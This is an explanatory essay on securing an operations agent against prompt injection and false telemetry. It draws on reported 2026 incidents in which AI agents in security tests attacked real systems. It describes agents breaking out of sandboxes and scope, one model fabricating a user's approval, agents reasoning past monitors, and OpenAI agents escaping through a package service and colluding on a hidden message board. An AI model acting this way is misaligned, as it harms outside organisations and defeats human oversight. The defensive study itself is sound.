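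A safeguard against one danger can also weaken the defence against another, as happened in Fable 5.1's test. A separate filter for cybersecurity risks passed about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself. Every successful attack was against the older model. The requests Fable 5.1 answered may have been easier to handle, so this doesn't prove that it would resist every attack on its own. But the retailer's ML team could choose a robust model and get a weaker one for the requests that look suspicious. Anthropic says it is working on how these filters interact.

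A filter can also check a model's output. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Fable 5.1 was tested as a browser agent in 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Attacks succeeded in 10 scenarios without these safeguards and in none with auto mode on. This is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model and had not adapted them to auto mode.

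Injected instructions are hard to filter out of the shop agent's logs because real logs are full of text that resembles instructions, such as "retry the request" or "contact an administrator". The attacker's note is also hard to detect because it is a polite sentence about ticket contents. A stricter filter would miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms.

### Policy in front of the model

A CNCF article on running language models on Kubernetes recommends routing all traffic through a gateway in front of the model that detects injections, filters output, and restricts which models may run and which tools they may use. Kubernetes can schedule and isolate a model, but it can't determine whether to allow a prompt or whether a response contains a password. The article advises against making these decisions in the software that runs the model, because mixing the two jobs makes both harder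 to understand and change.

This is good advice about where to put the rules, because a gateway applies the same rules after the retailer changes models, and the platform team can review them without reading the harness's code. A gateway can enforce restrictions on models and tools exactly, but it can only estimate whether a text contains an injection or a secret, and moving a rule there doesn't improve that estimate. Keeping both kinds of rule in one gateway can make them seem equally reliable.

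The article overstates how far commercial services handle these controls for their customers. The developer of the retailer's model can look for injected instructions, but it cannot know that contractors read the ticket queue. Training the model to resist injection is also compatible with the article's argument, which is about the software that serves the model, not the model's own behaviour.

Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, recommends treating a language model as an untrusted code generator and assuming that it may follow any malicious instruction it reads. On that assumption, the retailer should concentrate on the exact rules. The ticket tool currently accepts any text, but a gateway could accept only requests in this form:

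```yaml
tool: create_ticket
arguments:
  queue:   {one_of: [operations]}
  service: {one_of: [storefront, checkout, payment]}
  fault:   {one_of: [slow, failing, database_overloaded]}
added_by_gateway: [incident_number, time]
other_arguments: reject
```

The agent can no longer put a password in a ticket, whatever it reads in the logs. Engineers who need details can use the incident number to find the logs, which have their own access rules. In theory, the agent could still leak information through its choice of service and fault. The nine possible combinations carry about three bits per ticket, so sending a random 16-character password would take around 30 tickets. A limit on tickets per night would deal with that.

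However, the agent can no longer explain its diagnosis in the ticket, and the explanation may be the most useful part. The retailer could keep a free-text field for tickets that only its own engineers can read. Martin recommends the same general approach of fixed formats, type checks and range checks, with as few judgements by a model as possible.

### What penetration testers found

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when such limits are missing or poorly designed. The IBM Research team tested two proprietary systems in 2025 and reviewed the code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in February 2026.

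The first system proposed fixes for bugs reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone who could report a bug could include instructions that were invisible on the page but that the assistant could read. When a report contradicted the code, the assistant often treated the report as correct. Its command tool accepted commands that matched a list of approved patterns, but some approved commands could start other programs. The testers ran their own code on the company's servers and reached copies of other repositories.

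The second system let customers build agents that ran Python code. Its model identified one requested program as possibly unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page also ran customers' code without involving the model, so training the model could not have closed that route.

The fixes that the paper recommends belong to several layers:

| Finding | Layer of the fix |
|---|---|
| Hidden text changed the proposed code fixes | Harness: clean the input and check the output |
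| Approved commands could start forbidden programs | Tool: run it in a sandbox and check what each call does |
| Containers could connect to any outside address | Network: allow only listed destinations |
| The first system's container could read copies of other repositories | Identity: limit access to the current task |
| Data from one session remained available in later ones | Container storage: clean it between sessions |
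| Monitoring ignored the activity because it came from a trusted internal service | Logging: record the agent's reasoning and tool calls |

Most of these fixes fall to the platform team and none requires a change to the model, partly because penetration testers look for ways into a system. Two systems are too few to show how common the faults are, but the first development team had wrongly assumed that its existing cloud security would be enough because it had protected ordinary applications.

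OpenClaw had more defences, including lists of permitted users and sandboxes for many tools. However, its main session ran outside the sandbox by default, with all the user's permissions. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent change the settings meant to restrain it. Eykholt and colleagues also found OpenClaw's layers of rules so complex that users could easily weaken them by mistake.

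### CaMeL: choosing the actions before reading the data

Tool limits leave a gap wherever the agent needs a powerful tool and also reads untrusted text. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, addresses this gap by separating the two. It works as follows:

1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program that carries out the request. It never reads the contents of logs, emails or web pages.
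2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs to extract something from untrusted text, it calls a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return data in a format that the program specifies.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. If the program computes a new value from old ones, the new value inherits their restrictions.
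5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, and then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

Suppose an engineer asks the shop agent to find out why checkout is slow and to open a ticket for the contractors. In simplified form, the privileged model might write:

```python
logs = read_logs("checkout")
summary = quarantined_model("Describe the fault in one sentence.", logs)
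create_ticket(queue="contractors", text=summary)
```

The attacker's note in `logs` can't add a fourth line to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before the logs were read. The note could still cause the quarantined model to include the password in its one-sentence summary. The interpreter would then refuse the call, because the labels show that the summary comes from logs only the retailer's staff may read, and contractors can read the ticket.

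It would also refuse a harmless summary, because the label depends on where the text came from, not on what it contains. The retailer would have to let an engineer release each summary, or restrict summaries to a few fixed answers and write a rule that lets contractors see them.

In the June 2025 version of its paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for a system without defences. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that model developers charge for. These figures are over a year old, and newer models may write better programs. The guarantee depends on a correct interpreter, correct policies and a trustworthy request, but not on the model's skill.

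The last condition is hard for the shop agent to meet, because an alert usually starts the agent, and an attacker may have influenced the alert's text. The harness would have to build the request from a fixed template, using only the service name and alert type.

A larger difficulty is that incidents rarely follow a plan. If the logs point to the database, the agent should look there next, but a program written in advance must already include that step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) studies this problem for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Its planner writes out all the branches before it receives any screen contents. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. It stopped injected text from adding actions, but an attacker could still change what was on the screen so that the program took the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this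 branch steering, and it needs a separate defence.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions a similar design, Microsoft's FIDES, which also tracks the flow of information to block injections by exact rules. A design like CaMeL would probably suit the retailer's routine jobs with predictable steps, such as a nightly report on failed orders. It is much less suited to diagnosing new faults.

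### False evidence in the logs

An attacker can manipulate an agent with false information instead of an instruction. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini and colleagues (2025) studied agents that diagnose faults from telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces a system produces). They showed that outsiders with no access to a system could get misleading text into its telemetry. The text gave a plausible but false explanation of an error, which led the agents to make harmful changes to the systems they managed.

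For example, the attacker's delivery note could imitate an error message saying that the current version of checkout is corrupt and the previous version works. An agent allowed to return to an earlier version might then restore it, along with an old security flaw. A filter that looks for commands could miss the note because it contains none. CaMeL would stop the note from adding a step to the program, but if the program already included "if the new version is faulty, go back to the old one", the note could trigger that branch.

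The researchers' defence, AIOpsShield, removes text that outsiders control from the telemetry before the agent reads it. This works because telemetry has a regular structure and diagnosis seldom requires the text that users typed. In their experiments, it reliably blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work. The retailer could do the same by replacing each delivery note in the logs with a placeholder that gives only the note's length. This would also have prevented the password leak, and unlike a filter, it doesn't depend on detecting which notes are malicious.

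Withholding the text of customers' notes from the agent has limits too. If checkout crashes whenever a note contains a certain character, the agent needs the text to find the cause. An attacker can also change the metrics without writing anything, by flooding the shop with real orders, and the agent may then do what the attacker wants even though its numbers are accurate. The gateway could reduce this risk by letting the agent return to an earlier version only if the new version has failed an automatic test that customers can't influence.

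### Asking a person

The remaining safeguard is to have a person approve each risky call. A reviewer can catch problems that no rule anticipated. For example, an engineer may know that contractors read the queue. Goel notes that this review also adds delay and leads to approval fatigue.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably fine, so the figure doesn't show how many people approved out of habit. But repeatedly approving harmless requests can create that habit. If an engineer receives 40 requests a day and only one every three months is harmful, they approve about 3,600 harmless ones in between. Claude Code now uses auto mode by default, so a classifier makes many of the decisions that users used to make.

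The retailer could measure how often engineers approve requests out of habit by occasionally inserting one that any attentive engineer would refuse, with the action disabled, and counting the approvals. If engineers approve a third of these, the retailer should assume that requiring approval stops at most two thirds of real attacks. It can then send engineers fewer requests by automatically allowing safe actions and blocking those it would never accept.

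The engineer also needs to know what the approval covers. The developers of the GitHub assistant told Eykholt and colleagues that users who tagged an issue were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The users couldn't see the hidden instructions, and they approved before the agent had chosen any actions. A better approval request would come from the harness after the agent has proposed a call. It would show the exact ticket text and who can read it, and would leave out the model's own description of the call, because injected text may have shaped it.

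Finally, the approval has to reach the harness by a route that the agent can't write to. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model quoted the user giving an approval that the user had never written. No attacker was involved, and such behaviour appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs Anthropic monitored. The check failed because it accepted text from the agent as proof of approval. If the engineer approves on a separate page, under their own login, neither the agent nor a note in the logs can produce the approval.

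## Changing how the model behaves when other controls fail

People misconfigure controls. If they leave a network open by mistake, the outcome depends on what the model does with that access. The most detailed evidence comes from four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, in which Claude models attacked real organisations during security tests. Anthropic later replayed parts of these runs many times, with small changes, to find out what would have made the models stop.

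### Seven runs on an open network

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access on. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. An outside company, Irregular, had built all the environments. Neither company knew about the internet access until July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs because OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data.

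The review found three incidents. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth that had occurred in January. It then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious.

| Model | How the exercise went off course | What the model did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The model made its own target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into another organisation's machine and read one person's data | It used up its token budget |
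| Opus 4.7, in four runs | It could not find the flag on the intended target | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and copied and deleted user records | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
| Mythos 5 | It chose a plan that needed a public package site | Published a malicious package, which 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
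| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into a neighbouring system that belonged to another company | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no monitor interrupted any of them. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

### Why Anthropic revised its explanation

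In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts had misinformed the models. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a real-looking website doesn't prove that the exercise has ended. The most recent of the three models had also stopped once it recognised a real company.

By September, Anthropic had changed its view. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs when its only evidence was what they had written. It now described two faults in their behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

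Mythos 5 gave the clearest example of biased reasoning. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and not okay. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the date as 2026. When real security scanners installed the package, the model described them as actors in the exercise.

Anthropic tested whether the evidence was too weak to recognise. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run in isolation, and they classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's output clearly identified such signs after only about 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31% during the period when it was working out whether the internet was real.

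The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributed the problem to an environment that accidentally gave the model false information, "and the model believed it". The experiment casts doubt on whether the model believed it, at least for Mythos 5. Anthropic also looked for unspoken doubts in the model's internal activity and found some hints, which it considers inconclusive.

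Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is compatible with finding fault in the models. All the harm passed through the network, and the exercises did not need the internet, so infrastructure could have prevented it. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on that one layer. Once it failed, little besides the models' own behaviour protected real systems.

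Isolation is not always an option, either. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

### What made the models stop

Anthropic studied the incidents mainly by reading the models' actions and written reasoning. It also used resampling to test what caused particular actions. The researchers went back to a chosen point in a run, edited what the model had just read, and let it continue from there many times. Differences between the edited and unedited versions show how the edit affected the model's behaviour.

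When Mythos 5 was given extra evidence that the internet was real, just before it committed to publishing the package, the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of continuations, with or without the extra evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. Even then, in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated site to publish to instead.

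Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was real, but had assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Evidence about permission therefore affected it much more than evidence about reality:

| What the researchers added | Only read from the real site | Tried to get in, scanned it or changed data | Left it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 17% | 33% |
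| A notice on the site forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 77% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The timing of an instruction also mattered. Anthropic inserted a reminder that the model was authorised to work only on the systems named in the task. When this was the last thing Mythos 5 read before a harmful step, it stopped 90% of the time. With one step of its own work in between, it stopped 55% of the time, and with three steps, 40%. Without the reminder, it never stopped. The other two models Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern, which the researchers call a momentum effect.

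The internal research model's decision to stop, which had reassured Anthropic in July, turned out to be lucky. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are closely linked, a model that fails to stop at first may never stop.

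Anthropic changed the same model's instructions to offer a command for ending a broken task without penalty. Starting from the point where the target had shut down, the model then gave up within four turns every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but its command didn't work.

A model's answers to questions during a run can depend on what it is told about who will read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to researchers' questions, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

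These experiments can't show exactly what would have happened in the original runs. Another Claude model invented the tool results after each edit, and the earlier harmful actions remained in the transcript, which may have encouraged more of them. Language models also graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the percentages.

### How often newer models take the same actions

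Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise to test other models from the start of a task. The only solution lay outside the stated scope. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outside organisation's system or planting a malicious package, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

A second test used ordinary programming and operations tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The two tests rank the models differently:

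| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did improve on Mythos 5, as Anthropic stresses, but in the security exercise they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Mythos 5 looks more like an exceptionally bad case than part of a steady trend. Progress is clearer in the sandbox test.

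Anthropic gives several reasons to doubt the exact rates. The environment was a language model that tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Nobody knows how often agents in ordinary use meet an impossible task with unclear permissions. In every harmful run, the model described the situation in its reasoning as fake in some way, which was correct in this test.

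A model that is willing to attack simulations can do real harm if it mistakes a real network for one, and Mythos 5 had described the real internet as a simulation. In the test, the newer models were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to act harmfully when they did. It's unclear whether they would do as well on a real network.

Results from replaying the original incidents were also mixed. Anthropic placed each model in the old transcripts just before a harmful step. Mythos 5.1 declined to take the step about 75% to 85% of the time, depending on the transcript. Opus 5 always declined in the transcript from Mythos 5 but almost never in the one from the internal research model.

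### Restrictions that Claude worked around

In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases, some of them on websites run by American government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four types. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and says they had minimal impact.

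They are still informative because Claude met restrictions here and looked for ways past them. The platform can close some of these routes. For example, if the retailer's fetch tool allows only listed sites, it should check both the address the agent asked for and the address where the request ends up, since a short link can redirect to any site. Submission of the sensitive form is harder to block, because a submission the user wanted and one nobody wanted can produce the same kind of request.

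Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. That works for a test that can use saved pages, but not for an agent whose job is to fill in forms on other companies' websites.

### One faulty setting can open every run

A team can combine the chance of a network fault with the chance that a model misuses it. Suppose a company runs 1,000 exercises like Anthropic's, and 1% of them have an open network. With the rates from the simulated exercise, the average number of harmful runs is:

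Mythos 5: 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.82 = 8.2

Mythos 5.1: 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.33 = 3.3

Switching to the newer model prevents about five harmful runs. Reducing the share of open networks to 0.1% while keeping the old model prevents about seven. Making both changes leaves an average of 0.3 harmful runs. These figures apply only to tasks with no solution in scope, and would be much too high for ordinary work.

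The averages are also misleading if the runs share a configuration. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments from one supplier. Suppose that a single template sets up the network for all 1,000 runs, with a 1% chance of being wrong. Each run still has a 1% chance of an open network, and the average number of harmful runs doesn't change. But the runs now succeed or fail together:

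| | A separate fault in each run | One shared template |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmful runs with Mythos 5 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Chance of no harmful runs in a batch of 1,000 | 0.03% | 99% |
| Harmful runs in a bad batch, Mythos 5 | Rarely more than 16 | About 820 |
| Harmful runs in a bad batch, Mythos 5.1 | Rarely more than 8 | About 330 |

With the shared template, past batches are a poor guide to the risk. The company has about a 61% chance of completing 50 batches without an open network (0.99⁵⁰), after which its staff could easily conclude that the isolation is sound. The next batch could still produce hundreds of intrusions.

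A shared model can also make failures happen together. In all four runs of the Opus 4.7 exercise, the model mistook the same real company for its target. A given exercise could mislead the model nearly every time or hardly ever, so the actual number of harmful runs in a bad batch might be far from 820.

However, a shared fault is easier to find before it does damage. A connection test in one sandbox would reveal an error in the template, whereas finding separate faults requires testing every sandbox. If the tests miss a shared fault, the model's behaviour determines whether a few runs cause harm or most do.

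### What a team can change without training a model

The retailer's ML team can't retrain its model, but it can choose another one. Anthropic's two tests suggest that the team should first test models on tasks like its own, because it would choose Sonnet 5 if it looked only at the security exercise and Mythos 5.1 if it looked only at sandbox escapes.

The team can also write an explicit scope. After the incidents, Anthropic asked its outside testers to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt. It recommends phrasing boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network, but a claim becomes false, and the model then has to guess what else in the prompt is wrong.

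For the shop agent, the scope could be:

```text
You may change only storefront, checkout and payment in the "shop" namespace.
Do not contact or change any other system, even if you can reach it.
If you cannot fix the fault within these limits, call hand_over and stop.
```

A scope at the start of a long task may lose its effect, as the reminders did for Mythos 5. The harness could repeat these three lines after every tool result, which uses some tokens but doesn't require an engineer to watch the run. The scope covers access that the agent's role or network policy allows by mistake, but it doesn't replace either of them. The agent may still ignore the scope, since Mythos 5 continued 10% of the time even with the reminder directly before the step.

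The last line of the scope lets the agent give up on a task by handing it over. The ML team should test the hand-over tool as carefully as the tools that make changes, because if it is broken, an agent with an impossible task has no approved way to stop.

The team should also avoid assigning impossible tasks. Anthropic now tells its testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution. OpenAI found strong evidence for this advice in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. Some of that difference may arise because the tasks were hard, not because they were impossible, since agents also spent longer on hard tasks.

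An operations team can't always know whether a task is possible. For example, the shop agent can't fix a fault in the payment provider's systems, but the alert for that fault may look like any other. A time limit would help. If checkout has not recovered after 20 minutes, the harness ends the run and calls an engineer before the agent starts looking for more unusual solutions.

### The effect of a production harness and prompt

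After the intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its scope while attempting the same evaluation. In preliminary experiments that kept the model fixed, the rate with OpenAI's production harness and system prompt was less than 1% of the rate with the shorter, more generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models. Deployers could also make such changes to the harness and prompt.

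The report doesn't give the number of runs or the rates themselves, which a deployer would want to know. If the original rate was 50%, the new one is below 0.5%, and if it was 2%, the new one is below 0.02%. OpenAI says only that the rate "can" drop this far, so other tasks may show a smaller effect. The report also attributes the improvement to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. And because OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, readers can't tell which mattered more.

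Even so, the result should worry a team that connects a model to powerful tools with a two-line prompt, because its agent may behave more like the research baseline than like the developer's own product, even though the model is the same. The retailer could test this by running its agent on the same past incidents with a minimal prompt and with the full one, and counting the actions outside the agent's scope.

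A harness can also include a monitor, but biased reasoning can mislead monitors too. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the incident records, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But in the internal research model's run, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm, and it flagged nothing when given just the actions and results. A team that uses such a monitor should run it twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without.

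### Training a model to accept failure

Only the developer, or an ML team that trains its own model, can change the model's default behaviour. Anthropic had prepared some training for situations like the incidents. This training made ordinary tasks impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early examples of these tasks and another without them. The second version's training also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. This version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic also had weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy, so it released the second version. It now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

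In a later experiment, the researchers continued training a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training, using a wider range of these tasks. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average fell from about 5.2 at the midpoint to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Anthropic also tested whether faulty training makes models behave worse by training a model on 80 of its own training environments in which models had cheated or reviewers had found that they could. Anthropic reports that the model became strongly motivated to achieve high scores. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox, attacked internal and outside systems, and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring. The same model without this training didn't behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. In a simplified re-creation of the Hugging Face intrusion, the specially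 trained model attacked the simulated site in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

This supports the idea behind DeepSeek's access rules, that closing shortcuts during training can improve how a model behaves elsewhere. But Anthropic chose these environments for their faults, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few faulty environments would cause among many sound ones.

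It also doesn't fully explain the incidents. Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Milder forms appeared during training, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, but they didn't become more common as training went on.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several kinds of alignment training on older Claude models. Their main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing somebody for a crime. The results depended heavily on the content of the training examples:

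| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

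The conversations in the last row resembled the tests least, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI took no actions. They were as effective as a dataset 28 times the size that closely resembled the tests, and they led to better results in a separate, broader audit. The researchers conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can work better than only showing it good behaviour. The quality of the explanations also mattered. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

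Training on documents about those principles, together with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Nearly all of the older safety training had consisted of chats without tools, so the team also made a simpler change, adding tool descriptions to such chats even though the requests didn't require tools. Misbehaviour in the tests fell substantially, which suggests that a model that behaves well in conversation may not behave equally well as an agent.

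### Where alignment training fails to carry over

The study also found that training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not improve results in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

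One reason is that the same good behaviour can have different causes. Researchers at OpenAI compare this to an image classifier that learns to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. It gives the right answers in training but fails on images from a new hospital. Similarly, a model might behave well because it has learned what its grader rewards. An operations agent trained this way might stay within its scope in situations that resemble a test but exceed it during a real incident.

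Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a related problem, in which two models trained on identical alignment examples can adopt different values. Before giving the models these examples, the researchers trained them on documents about the models' intended behaviour, and the values they adopted could differ depending on those documents. The researchers also used this method to reduce misbehaviour.

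New failures also keep appearing after developers fix the known ones. In July 2026, after substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic described frontier models altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting for them. Its audits before the release of Mythos 5 had not revealed how severe that model's misbehaviour could be. Those audits had never included an exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real.

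The retailer can't inspect its model's training, but it can test the behaviour that matters most to it. The platform team could set up a harmless decoy service outside the shop agent's scope and leave it reachable. The ML team would ask the agent to fix faults that require changing the decoy, and count how often it hands over to an engineer instead. If the agent leaves the decoy unchanged in all 300 trials, its true failure rate under those conditions is probably below 1%. The teams should repeat the trials whenever the developer replaces the model, and vary the faults, because an agent that has learned to recognise one decoy may still change a real service.

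## A case where isolation, behaviour and escalation all failed

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Claude's intrusions had begun with networks left open by mistake, but OpenAI had blocked its agents' direct internet access, and that block held. The agents got out through a service that OpenAI had given them for another purpose. OpenAI's staff had already found agents misusing that service three times.

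OpenAI described the events in a technical report and added some details in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on an OpenAI model to read most of them. OpenAI limited their study to the period from June 26 to July 13 and excluded its own response, so the public account of who noticed what comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

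### From a missing file to a break-in

The behaviour began during training. On May 12, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on OpenAI's internal package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and added their own. Most of the agents involved in July were attempting ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a specified flaw in real software and retrieve a flag.

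| Date in 2026 | What happened | What gave way |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent stores a file on the package service | Limits on what agents could write there |
| May 12–13 | Agents start leaving notes for one another | Isolation between separate runs |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the package service | Egress control |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights over the service | The service's authentication, through an unknown flaw |
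| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | Escalation |
| July 4–6 | Agents overload the service; responders find the intrusion and rebuild it | Detection, which had missed the continuing intrusion |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests | The decision to restart |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and build a new message board | Egress control, because the repair left other routes open |
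| July 9 | Agents gain full control of the virtual machine around a sandbox, and break into an application on Modal, a cloud provider | The sandbox; the application's own security |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the public web | The account owners' protection of their credentials |
| July 11–13 | Agents run code on 41 Hugging Face workers and gain administrator access to a cluster | Hugging Face's file processing and account permissions |
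| July 19 | Agents gain administrator rights on an OpenAI cluster, and OpenAI starts to stop the test | Isolation of the machine and the cluster's permissions |
| July 20–25 | OpenAI connects the two incidents and shuts down the main model involved | |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and cut off the agents' access on July 13. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days, more than 40% of them on July 11. The agents took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

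### The way around the network block

The agents' containers could not contact the internet directly, but some tasks needed software packages. OpenAI therefore ran Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, inside its own network. Many workloads used the same credential for it. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet on request and stored data that other agents could read, so agents could use it to reach the internet indirectly and to communicate with each other.

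On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent from connecting directly to the internet, even though the agent had taken control of its virtual machine. The agent then went through the package service.

According to OpenAI, agents built the original message board with credentials it had issued to them, so they didn't need to exploit a security flaw. Wijk and colleagues add that the permissions agents needed to install packages also let them create folders, whose names could carry messages. Removing the shared credential on July 5 and 6 therefore didn't prevent a new board. To prevent one, OpenAI would have needed a separate package service for each run, or a fixed set of packages that agents could only read.

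### Administrator rights and privileged pods

At Hugging Face, the agents first ran code in a single pod. That pod's service account could read a secret belonging to a tool that manages access to the company's clusters. With that secret, the agents gained administrator-level access to one cluster, and they also created a privileged pod in another. All this took less than 13 hours. At OpenAI on July 19, agents took control of a machine, became cluster administrators and created privileged pods.

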